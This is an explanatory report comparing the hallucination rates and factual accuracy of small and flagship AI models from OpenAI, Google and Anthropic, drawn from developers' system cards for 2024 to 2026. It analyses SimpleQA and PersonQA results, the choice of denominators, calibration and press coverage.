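# Hallucination rates of small and flagship AI models in developers' own reports, 2024 to 2026

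## What a hallucination rate counts, and which models are compared

A hallucination is a confident false statement of fact by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A hallucination rate measures how often a model makes such statements on a particular test. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish these rates, or related accuracy scores, in the system cards (also called model cards) that accompany new models and report their test results and known risks. Some cards cover both a company's flagship, its most capable model, and the smaller, cheaper and faster models it also sells. In the results from 2024 to 2026, the small models consistently answer fewer factual questions correctly than the flagships. Whether they also hallucinate more depends on how often they decline to answer and on what the developer divides the errors by.

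### Small tiers and their flagships

A small-tier model is a cheaper, faster version of a developer's flagship. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. OpenAI priced its flagship, GPT‑5.6 Sol, at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, the middle model, Terra, at half that, and the smallest, Luna, at $1 and $6 (OpenAI, 2026, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*). The gap soon grew much wider. GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026 at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), while the flagship of that generation, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 and $50, a hundred times as much (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Anthropic then matched Luna's price with Claude Haiku 5.5 for workloads of up to 100,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude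 Haiku 5.5*).

Customers use small models to run the same simple operation many times or to get a reply immediately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists uses that include summaries, database queries, classification and live customer support. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* has a similar list, with large-scale document analysis near the top. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* advertised coding performance close to that of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model then five months old, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Some people use a small model without choosing to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, a mini version took over once a user reached the usage limit.

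To show what a buyer gives up by choosing the cheaper model, a comparison has to be with the flagship of the same generation, on the same test and with the same settings. Developers often compare a model with its predecessor instead, which measures progress between releases. OpenAI mostly did this for the GPT-5 models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Luna in its written finding on factual errors. Settings matter because GPT-5, for instance, came in a fast "main" variant and a slower "thinking" variant that reasons before it replies, so the thinking mini should be compared with the thinking flagship. Taking both figures from one document is also safer, because OpenAI retests older models and the results can change. Its April 2025 flagship, o3, had an accuracy of 0.49 on one test at launch and 0.54 on the same test that August.

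| Period | Developer | Small tier | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | o1-preview |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | o1 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o4-mini | o3 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking-mini and thinking-nano | GPT-5 thinking |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
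| 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Late 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Early 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

In June 2026, OpenAI replaced the names "mini" and "nano" with "Terra" and "Luna". The number now marks the generation, and the name marks what OpenAI called a durable capability tier. The tiers have since changed, however. Sol was the flagship in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July, but by late September GPT-6 Sol was the lower-cost alternative to Astra, and the GPT-6 card introduced no Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, covers only those two models. Comparing GPT-6 Luna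 with GPT-6 Sol therefore means comparing a small model with a middle one.

Some of Google's small models have no fully released flagship to match. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro, the counterpart to 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, only as an experimental model. The same list has Flash models numbered 3.5 to 3.8, all from 2026, but no Pro model with any of those numbers. The next large model listed is Gemini 4 Argon, in October.

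It is unclear which Anthropic model counts as the flagship. ITdaily's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 4.5* named Sonnet 4.5 as the flagship at the time, at three times Haiku's price. In 2026 Anthropic added a premium line, Claude Fable, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* soon described Opus as "once-flagship". Opus 5.5 is still the natural model to compare with Haiku 5.5, because they share a version number and Anthropic recommends using them together.

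### Recall from memory and faithfulness to a document

A model can get a fact wrong when it answers from memory or when it works from a text it has been given. If it is asked who won a certain prize in 2010 and given no other material, it can use only what training left in its parameters, the numerical weights that make up the model. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, and such questions test recall. Asking a model to summarize a contract instead tests faithfulness, or grounding, because the facts are in the text and the error to look for is a statement that the contract does not support.

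A summary can be faithful or accurate without being both. If the contract contains a wrong date, a faithful summary repeats it and is inaccurate. If the model adds a true fact that it learned in training but that isn't in the contract, the summary is accurate but unfaithful.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, tests recall and faithfulness separately. It measures recall with SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions that the model must answer without tools or documents. It measures faithfulness with FACTS Grounding, a set of 860 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance. In each task, the model writes a long answer from up to 32,000 tokens of supplied material, and three other models judge whether the answer stays within that material.

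The best-known figures for small models measure recall, or how well a model answers questions from memory. But in much of the work that developers advertise these models for, such as summarizing and analyzing documents, the user supplies the text. A poor recall score is a direct warning for someone who wants a cheap chatbot to answer general questions, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the same model summarizes contracts.

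Web search can affect hallucination rates because a model that can browse may look up a fact it cannot recall. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API, which other companies' software uses to call the models, do not use browsing. Results with browsing on and off measure different things, so they do not belong in one ranking.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

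The most common recall test is SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 short questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people.

Human annotators wrote the questions. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, that a web page supported, and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and it was kept only if the two answers agreed and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites.

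To estimate how many faulty questions remained, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the finished ones to a third annotator, whose answers matched the reference 94.4% of the time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were mistakes by the automatic grader and 13 were mistakes by the annotator. The other 28 came from real defects in the test, such as an ambiguous question or reputable sources that contradict each other. The researchers therefore put the test's own error rate at about 3%, which means that even a perfect model would score slightly below 100%.

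SimpleQA's results also depend heavily on a rule that annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Most of those models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make some questions slightly easier and get some signal on smaller models. Because of this selection, a model that gets half the questions wrong is not necessarily wrong half the time in ordinary use. The selection affects comparisons between models in the same family less, since they answer the same questions. With 4,326 questions, chance in the choice of questions shifts a rate near 50% by only about 1.5 percentage points either way.

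A language model does the grading. It sees the question, the reference answer and the reply, and assigns one of three grades:

- Correct: the reply contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- Not attempted: the reply leaves out the full answer but contradicts nothing. "I don't know" falls here.

The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. The "incorrect" column includes tentative errors as well as confident ones, so it is somewhat broader than the usual definition of a hallucination. In one of the grader's worked examples, a reply that Barack Obama has three children counts as incorrect even though it comes with an admission of not knowing their names.

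Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models and found that a model's short answer often differs from what it writes about the same fact in a longer text. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduced the set of that name mentioned above, which corrects the original SimpleQA by removing wrong labels, duplicates and topical bias.

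OpenAI has published very little about PersonQA, its other recall test. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes it in one sentence as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people that measures accuracy on attempted answers. OpenAI adds that both tests aim to elicit hallucinations. The card does not give the number of questions, a sample item or the grading rules. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, and without its size they cannot work out how large a gap between two models would be unlikely to arise by chance.

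### What to divide by

In the same card, OpenAI calls o4-mini's weak PersonQA result expected because "smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". The claim about world knowledge concerns how many questions a model gets right. Checking the claim about hallucination requires choosing a denominator for the rate, such as all questions or only those the model attempted.

Suppose a model is asked T questions. It answers C correctly and W wrongly and abstains on N, so T = C + W + N. The table gives the main measures, calculated for two invented models on 100 questions. The small model answers 10 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 70. The large model answers 50 correctly and 45 wrongly, and abstains on 5.

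| Measure | Formula | Cautious small model | Bold large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/T | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong-answer share | W/T | 20% | 45% |
| Error rate among attempts | W/(C+W) | 67% | 47% |
| Error rate when not correct | W/(W+N) | 22% | 90% |
| Net score | (C−W)/T | −10% | +5% |
| F-score | 2C/(2C+2W+N) | 15% | 51% |

The small model has less than half the large model's wrong-answer share, but a higher error rate among attempts. It attempts 30 questions and gets 20 wrong (67%), while the large model attempts 95 and gets 45 wrong (47%). The wrong-answer share is the error rate among attempts multiplied by the share of questions attempted. A model can therefore lower its wrong-answer share by abstaining more, without learning any new facts, and a model that never answers has a wrong-answer share of zero.

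The error rate when not correct measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, but not how often it lacks the answer. A model with 95 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would score 100%, the worst possible result, but would still be the best source of facts in this example.

Net score subtracts one point for each error, but the size of that penalty is a choice. Wei and colleagues describe a general version in which a wrong answer loses p points, making the score (C − pW)/T. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds p/(1+p), which is one half at p = 1 and nine tenths at p = 9. In the example, the large model leads when p is below 1.6. The small model leads when p is above 1.6, but both scores are then negative, and a model that always abstained would beat them both. A high p is reasonable where a wrong answer does real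 damage, as with a drug dose, but not for a pub quiz.

The results for SimpleQA Verified use the F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are correct. A known weakness of the F-score is that guessing always raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% sure. Weak models gain from much less certain guesses, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds roughly half the model's current F-score. A small model with an F-score of 10% gains from any guess with more than a 5% chance of being right.

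OpenAI's tables for SimpleQA and PersonQA include a "hallucination rate", which the o3 and o4-mini card describes only as a check on how often the model hallucinated. It most likely means wrong answers as a share of all questions (W/T). OpenAI says o3 has a higher rate than its predecessor o1 because o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. Extra attempts raise W/T in this way, but they raise wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, W/(C+W), only if the added answers are wrong more often than the rest. The published figures alone can't show which rate OpenAI used, because accuracy plus either rate never exceeds 100%.

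Elsewhere, OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for different measures. In the GPT-5 card, the rate for long answers is the percentage of individual factual claims that contain an error. In the GPT-5.6 card, it is the percentage of responses that contain any error. A response with twenty claims, one of them false, would score 5% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

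## 2024: the first figures for small models

OpenAI released SimpleQA on October 30, 2024, with results for eight models, including three small models and their flagship counterparts. Wei and colleagues reported the share of questions that each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly, or did not attempt. The error rates in the last column are calculated from those shares.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Error rate among attempts |
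|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 89% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 61% |

The paper lists the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly, but its figure for GPT-4o, 38.0%, must be an error. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly, and its share of attempted questions cannot be lower than that. The correct figure is 38.6%.

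In every pair, the small model answered about a fifth as many questions correctly as its flagship. The gaps had been much smaller on earlier tests such as MMLU, a widely quoted multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, lists MMLU scores of 82.0% for GPT-4o mini and 88.7% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, the same two models score 9.5% and 40.1%. On MMLU, a model can recognize the right answer or eliminate wrong ones, and many of the questions cover textbook material. SimpleQA gives no options and asks about details that few web pages mention, such as the day a particular album went gold.

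OpenAI got similar accuracy figures when it ran the test again. The same list has o1-mini at 7.6%, o1-preview at 42.4% and three versions of GPT-4o between 38.8% and 40.1%, all within two percentage points of the paper's figures. The list does not include the share of wrong answers. It also has no entry for Claude 3 Haiku, so Haiku's SimpleQA result comes from a single table published by a competitor.

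### GPT-4o mini answered, Claude 3 Haiku declined

GPT-4o mini attempted about 4,290 of the 4,326 questions and got about 3,900 wrong. Claude 3 Haiku attempted about 1,070 and got about 850 wrong. Haiku gave fewer correct answers than GPT-4o mini but made less than a quarter as many errors. It also got far fewer questions wrong than o1-preview, the most accurate model in the paper.

Part of this contrast could arise because the questions were chosen from ones OpenAI's models had got wrong. Wei and colleagues tested the Claude models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, and concluded from Claude's low scores that they were probably hard for leading models in general. The selection may still have raised the OpenAI models' error counts somewhat, but it can hardly explain why one small model declined 0.9% of the questions and the other 75.3%.

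Haiku gave few wrong answers because it rarely answered. About one in five of the answers it did give were correct, compared with nearly two in five for Opus. If Haiku had attempted as many questions as Opus at its own error rate, it would have answered about 48% of the questions wrong, compared with 37% for Opus. The figure would probably have been even higher, because models tend to decline the questions they are least likely to get right.

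The two Claude models have almost the same net score, −14.5% for Haiku and −13.4% for Opus. Haiku scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 6% larger than the reward for a correct one. In the two OpenAI pairs, the size of the penalty does not change the order, because the flagship in each pair gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

The OpenAI pairs differed in whether the small model declined more questions than the larger one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both answered 99% of the questions, so GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 29.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 29.7 points higher. o1-mini's accuracy was 34.6 points below o1-preview's, but its share of wrong answers was only 15.3 points higher because it declined to answer an additional 19.3% of the questions.

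When OpenAI launched o1-mini in September at 80% below the price of o1-preview, it recommended the model for work that needs reasoning but not broad world knowledge (OpenAI, 2024). It said o1-mini knew about as much about dates, biographies and trivia as small models such as GPT-4o mini. SimpleQA results supported this seven weeks later, with accuracies of 8.1% for o1-mini and 8.6% for GPT-4o mini. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, o1-mini had scored 70.0% and o1-preview 44.6%, but o1-mini answered only about a fifth as many SimpleQA questions correctly as o1-preview.

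### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic was already measuring abstention when it launched the Claude 3 models in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company trained for fewer claims that the model could itself identify as false. To check the result, it sorted answers into correct, incorrect and unsure, much as SimpleQA later did. It described three sets of questions:

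- 100Q Hard has 100 questions on obscure subjects, such as how the Berkeley Bowl got its name. Anthropic picked them to draw dubious or incorrect answers from its older Claude 2 models.
- Easy-Medium QA has about 60 simpler questions, such as who created Esperanto and when. It checks that a model does not decline things it should know.
- Multi-factual asks several related things at once, for example when Harvey Mudd College was founded, who paid for it and when classes began. Anthropic wrote these questions from passages in published articles.

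On 100Q Hard, Claude 3 Opus answered 46.5% of questions correctly, almost twice Claude 2.1's score. On Multi-factual it scored 62.8%, against 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and its rate of incorrect answers was about half as high. These results compare a flagship only with its predecessor, as the written results have no corresponding figures for Haiku. The 100Q Hard comparison also favors Opus because Anthropic chose questions that tended to trip up the Claude 2 family. With only 100 questions, a score near 50% can vary by about 10 points either way by chance, depending on which questions are chosen.

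All of Anthropic's models, including Haiku, got nearly perfect accuracy on Easy-Medium QA. The fivefold gap on SimpleQA therefore reflects a difference in knowledge of obscure facts. A small model will probably give the right scientific name for a well-known parrot, but it is more likely to make mistakes about minor awards, local television stations and the spouses of linguists.

Anthropic also noted that a model that often declines to answer will make fewer mistakes but will miss some borderline questions it would have answered correctly. Haiku's SimpleQA result later illustrated this trade-off. Its 5.1% is a lower limit on what it could recall, because some of its guesses would have been right if it had attempted the other three quarters of the questions. GPT-4o mini attempted almost every question, so its 8.6% is much closer to the most it could recall. The small gap between the two scores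 therefore doesn't show which model could recall more.

The same model card also has results for facts that the user supplies. In the Needle in a Haystack test, Anthropic hid a sentence in a large set of documents and asked a question that only that sentence could answer. Opus found it 99.4% of the time on average and Haiku 95.9%. With 200,000 tokens of documents, roughly the length of a very long novel, the figures were 98.3% and 91.9%. Haiku again did worse, but the gap was much smaller than on SimpleQA. The test measures whether a model can find a fact, not whether it adds unsupported claims when it writes a summary.

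Anthropic issued two addenda to the card in 2024, one in June for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in October for Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Sonnet. Neither repeated the card's three factual tests. Both included Haiku in a chart of human preferences labeled "Honesty". Crowdworkers tried to get the models to say something false, saw two replies at a time and picked the more honest one. The chart shows the share of comparisons each model won against a baseline model, whose own rate is 50% by definition.

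In Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, Claude 3 Haiku won 36% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's October *Model Card Addendum* used the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the baseline instead. Against it, the new small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 42% of its comparisons, the same as Claude 3 Opus, the flagship of seven months earlier. Claude 3 Haiku won 30%.

These win rates are weak evidence about hallucination because they measure only which of two replies a rater preferred, and both replies might be false, or both true. The raters were also trying to trick the models, which most users don't do. Claude 3 Haiku lost to Opus in this test but gave a smaller share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, so which model a buyer thought was safer could have depended on which result they saw.

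### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A model that makes many mistakes is less dangerous if it signals which of its answers are doubtful. Wei and colleagues tested whether models do this by measuring calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence.

In their first test, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 bands by stated confidence and calculated the accuracy of each band. Because the prompt always asked for a guess, the result reflects how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, not how readily it abstains.

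Answers with higher stated confidence were correct more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. In both OpenAI pairs, the flagship was better calibrated than the small model (GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview compared with o1-mini). Earlier research had also found that larger models were better calibrated.

The second test measured calibration by how often a model repeated an answer, rather than by its stated confidence. The researchers asked a model the same question 100 times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and took the most common answer. A calibrated model should be right on about 60% of the questions where that answer appears in 60 of the 100 replies. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The small models were again worse calibrated than their flagships.

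Wei and colleagues showed these results as charts and gave no single number for the difference between a small model and its flagship. Their comparison by size covers only OpenAI's models, so it cannot show whether Claude 3 Haiku judged its own answers well. The choice of questions probably made the models look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of ten answers and gets eight right. It is perfectly calibrated on those ten, but a test that favors the two questions it got wrong will make it look overconfident.

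Even so, the finding matters to anyone who plans to use a small model and filter out its unreliable answers, for instance by discarding every answer with a stated confidence below 80%. In both OpenAI pairs, the small model's stated confidence was less reliable for such filtering, and the small model also made more errors.

A model can be fairly well calibrated and still answer when its chances of being right are poor, if its training has rewarded it for trying. Of the questions o1-preview failed to answer correctly on the main test, it answered 84% wrongly and declined 16%. For o1-mini, the worse calibrated of the two, the figures were 69% and 31%.

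### Early explanations

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, attributed the low accuracy of GPT-4o mini and o1-mini to their size, since smaller models typically have less world knowledge. The figures for o1-mini support this. According to OpenAI, it went through the same intensive reinforcement learning as o1, a stage of training that rewards successful reasoning, but it was smaller and its initial training concentrated on science and mathematics. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was still no better than that of GPT-4o mini, which had no such reinforcement learning, so learning to reason evidently did not make up for facts the model had never stored.

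Both o1 models declined more questions than the two GPT-4o models, and OpenAI suggested in the announcement that they might be using their reasoning to recognize when they did not know an answer. That may partly explain the difference among those four models, the only ones the announcement discussed. It is a poor general rule, though, because the paper's results show that Claude 3 Haiku, which was not a reasoning model of this kind, declined far more often than o1-mini. Anthropic's deliberate training against false claims seems a more likely reason for Claude 3 Haiku's high rate.

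The Decoder (2024), a news site about AI, reported that the smaller Claude models declined to answer more often when uncertain, and called this a desirable response that showed they recognized the limits of their knowledge. The results give this some support, since Haiku was right on 21% of the questions it attempted, while GPT-4o mini, which attempted nearly all of them, was right on 9%. If the two models had about the same knowledge, Haiku was attempting the questions it was most likely to get right. But it recognized its limits only in part, since about four in five of the answers it gave were wrong.

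The Decoder corrected its article two days after publishing it. The site had overlooked how the questions were selected, and so had presented the low scores as a measure of general factual ability.

OpenAI's explanation based on model size fits the accuracy results in all three pairs, but it does not predict the share of wrong answers. That share was about 50% higher for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-4o and about a third higher for o1-mini than for o1-preview, but Claude 3 Haiku's share was only about half that of Claude 3 Opus.

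## Early 2025: o3-mini and o4-mini

OpenAI published the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, 2025. The card's only test of factual recall is PersonQA, the unpublished set of questions about people. OpenAI (2025) gave an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for o3-mini and two earlier models. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

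| PersonQA, January 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Declined | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 19.6% | 27.4% | 53.0% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini (probably) | 28.4% | 52.4% | 19.2% | 65% |

The third model is uncertain because it is named "GPT 4o-mini" in the column heading but GPT-4o in the text. The heading is probably right, because a month later OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 listed GPT-4o's rate as 30%, according to the press report *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025). OpenAI's conclusion that o3-mini performed as well as GPT-4o or better therefore seems to rest on a comparison with another small model. Even against that model, the conclusion holds only for the hallucination rate, since o3-mini's accuracy was 6.7 points lower.

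o3-mini's flagship at the time was o1. The card compares the two on bias and on following instructions but gives no PersonQA result for o1. That figure appeared in April, in the card for the next two models, and it was 16%. By OpenAI's headline measure, then, the small model hallucinated no more than the flagship.

The one-point difference between the two rates means little, since they come from different documents and the number of questions in PersonQA is unknown. If it had 1,000 questions, chance alone would move a rate near 15% by about two points either way.

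o3-mini was also much less useful than o1. Out of 100 questions, o3-mini gave about 22 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while o1 gave 47 right and 16 wrong. o3-mini kept its hallucination rate low by declining nearly two thirds of the questions. OpenAI did not explain why the model declined so many. It may have declined some questions about people because OpenAI also trains its models to withhold sensitive personal data, rather than because it was uncertain of the answer.

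### The o3 and o4-mini system card

o4-mini replaced o3-mini in April 2025, alongside a new flagship, o3. OpenAI tested both on SimpleQA and PersonQA and included o1 for comparison. The first two columns of figures are OpenAI's, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Declined | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0% | 51% |
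| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 9% | 48% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 16% | 57% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 37% | 25% |

The accuracy and hallucination rates on PersonQA cannot both be shares of the questions each model tried to answer, although OpenAI suggests this in both cards by describing the test as a measure of "accuracy on attempted answers". Every attempt is either right or wrong, so two such shares would add up to 100%. The reported rates add up to 92% for o3, 84% for o4-mini and 63% for o1.

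OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) breaks down a later SimpleQA run of o4-mini into 24% right answers, 75% wrong answers and 1% abstentions, and equates the error rate with the "rate of hallucination". These add up to 100%, so accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, and the remainder is the share the model declined to answer. OpenAI has not published such a breakdown for PersonQA, but the April card gives a single definition of each measure for both tests.

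On SimpleQA, o3 and o4-mini answered nearly every question. The accuracy of o4-mini was 29 points lower than o3's, and its hallucination rate was 28 points higher. The gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o the year before was almost identical.

The models differed more on PersonQA. o4-mini was wrong on 48% of all questions and 57% of those it attempted, so most of the answers it gave were false. Of the questions they attempted, o3 got 36% wrong and o1 got 25% wrong. o3-mini got 41% wrong, so it looks worse than o1 by this measure.

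### Testing the "less world knowledge" explanation

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's PersonQA result partly to smaller models having less world knowledge, and the accuracy figures support this. In OpenAI's *simple-evals* list, o4-mini scores within half a point of o3 on a set of mathematics problems (97.5% against 97.8%) and within three points on MMLU, but it scores 20.2% on SimpleQA, against 49.4% for o3.

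As with o1-mini, reasoning did not close the gap. OpenAI ran o3, o4-mini and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and no model's SimpleQA accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they could hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which helps explain why smaller models store fewer facts. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu estimated to be more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

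That capacity is less ample than it sounds because the limit assumes that training repeats each fact many times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that the measured capacity was 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Rare facts, the kind SimpleQA tests, are repeated much less than that.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested recall of obscure facts in 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. Newer models of a given size recalled no more than older ones, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. This fits OpenAI's results, in which o4-mini nearly matched o3 in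 mathematics but not in recall.

OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of o3 and o4-mini, so evidence about how size affects them is indirect. It did disclose the sizes of two models it released for anyone to download that August, about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. At the highest reasoning effort and without tools, the larger model scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and the smaller one 91.7%. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they scored 80.1% and 71.5%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) attributes the smaller model's lag on knowledge-related tasks to its size.

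OpenAI's claim that smaller models hallucinate more does not follow from its claim that they know less, because a model can decline to answer when it doesn't know. A model's hallucination rate is the share of questions it does not answer correctly, multiplied by the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining.

| PersonQA | Not answered correctly | Error rate when not correct | Hallucination rate |
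|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% | 19% | 15% |
| o1 | 53% | 30% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 64% | 75% | 48% |
| o3 | 41% | 80% | 33% |

OpenAI's explanation fits o4-mini and o3. When the models lacked the right answer, o4-mini guessed slightly less often than o3, so its higher hallucination rate came entirely from lacking the answer more often.

The explanation fits o4-mini and o1 poorly, although OpenAI applied it to them too. If o4-mini had guessed only as often as o1 did, it would have been wrong on about 19% of the questions instead of 48%. Most of the 32-point gap between them therefore came from o4-mini guessing more often. The calculation is rough because a model that guesses less also loses some lucky right answers, but that effect is too small to change the conclusion.

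o3-mini is the clearest counterexample. It was a small model with a low score for knowledge, and it still had a hallucination rate less than a third of o4-mini's. Its successor answered more questions correctly on both tests (36% against 22% on PersonQA, and 20% against 13% on SimpleQA), so on OpenAI's account it should have hallucinated less.

o3-mini may have been able to answer more questions than its accuracy shows. Li found that a model's refusal policy can hide tens of percentage points of what it could otherwise answer. If o3-mini had attempted as many PersonQA questions as o4-mini, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy by getting about 30% of the extra ones right, which is plausible because it got 59% right among those it did attempt. In that case, the two small models could answer equally many questions, and a difference in knowledge would explain none of the gap between 15% and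 48%.

In its September article, OpenAI later argued that small models need not hallucinate more than large ones. Given a question in Māori, for example, a small model with no ability in the language can answer "I don't know", while a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. The company added that estimating confidence well takes much less computation than answering accurately.

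Size also cannot explain why o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was twice o1's. o3 was the newer flagship and had higher accuracy on both tests. OpenAI pointed out that o3 made more claims, but said the cause needed more research. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The extra attempts are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right one does good.

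The September article gives a general reason why a developer might end up with models like this. Most published tests reward accuracy and treat a wrong answer and an abstention alike, so a model that guesses when it lacks the answer scores better than one that abstains. OpenAI did not say this happened with o3 and o4-mini, but it would fit their results, since both guessed in at least three quarters of the cases where they lacked the answer.

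### How the press reported the 48% figure

The PersonQA figures drew wide coverage, most of which compared the new models with older ones. The New York Times reported that o3 "hallucinated 33 percent of the time" on the test and o4-mini 48%, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*. Futurism called the 48% rate "abysmal". An incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, classified the results as an "AI Hazard", meaning a malfunction that could plausibly lead to harm (OECD's *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025)).

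The figures were accurate, but the passage in the Times left out the models' accuracy and the share of questions they declined. Readers therefore could not tell that o3 also gave more right answers than o1, or that o1's rate was low partly because it declined 37% of the questions. TechSpot reported that o3 and o4-mini were more prone to making things up than several earlier models, including o1-mini. However, the change was mainly in how many questions the models attempted. Among attempted questions, o4-mini and o1-mini were wrong about equally often (57% and 58%), and o3 was wrong much less often.

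Some accounts also did not distinguish clearly between the models or the tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up* applied the explanation about smaller models to o3 as well, although OpenAI had offered it only for o4-mini. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) gave a range of 33% to 79% for the two models, but the lower figure is o3's on PersonQA and the higher is o4-mini's on SimpleQA.

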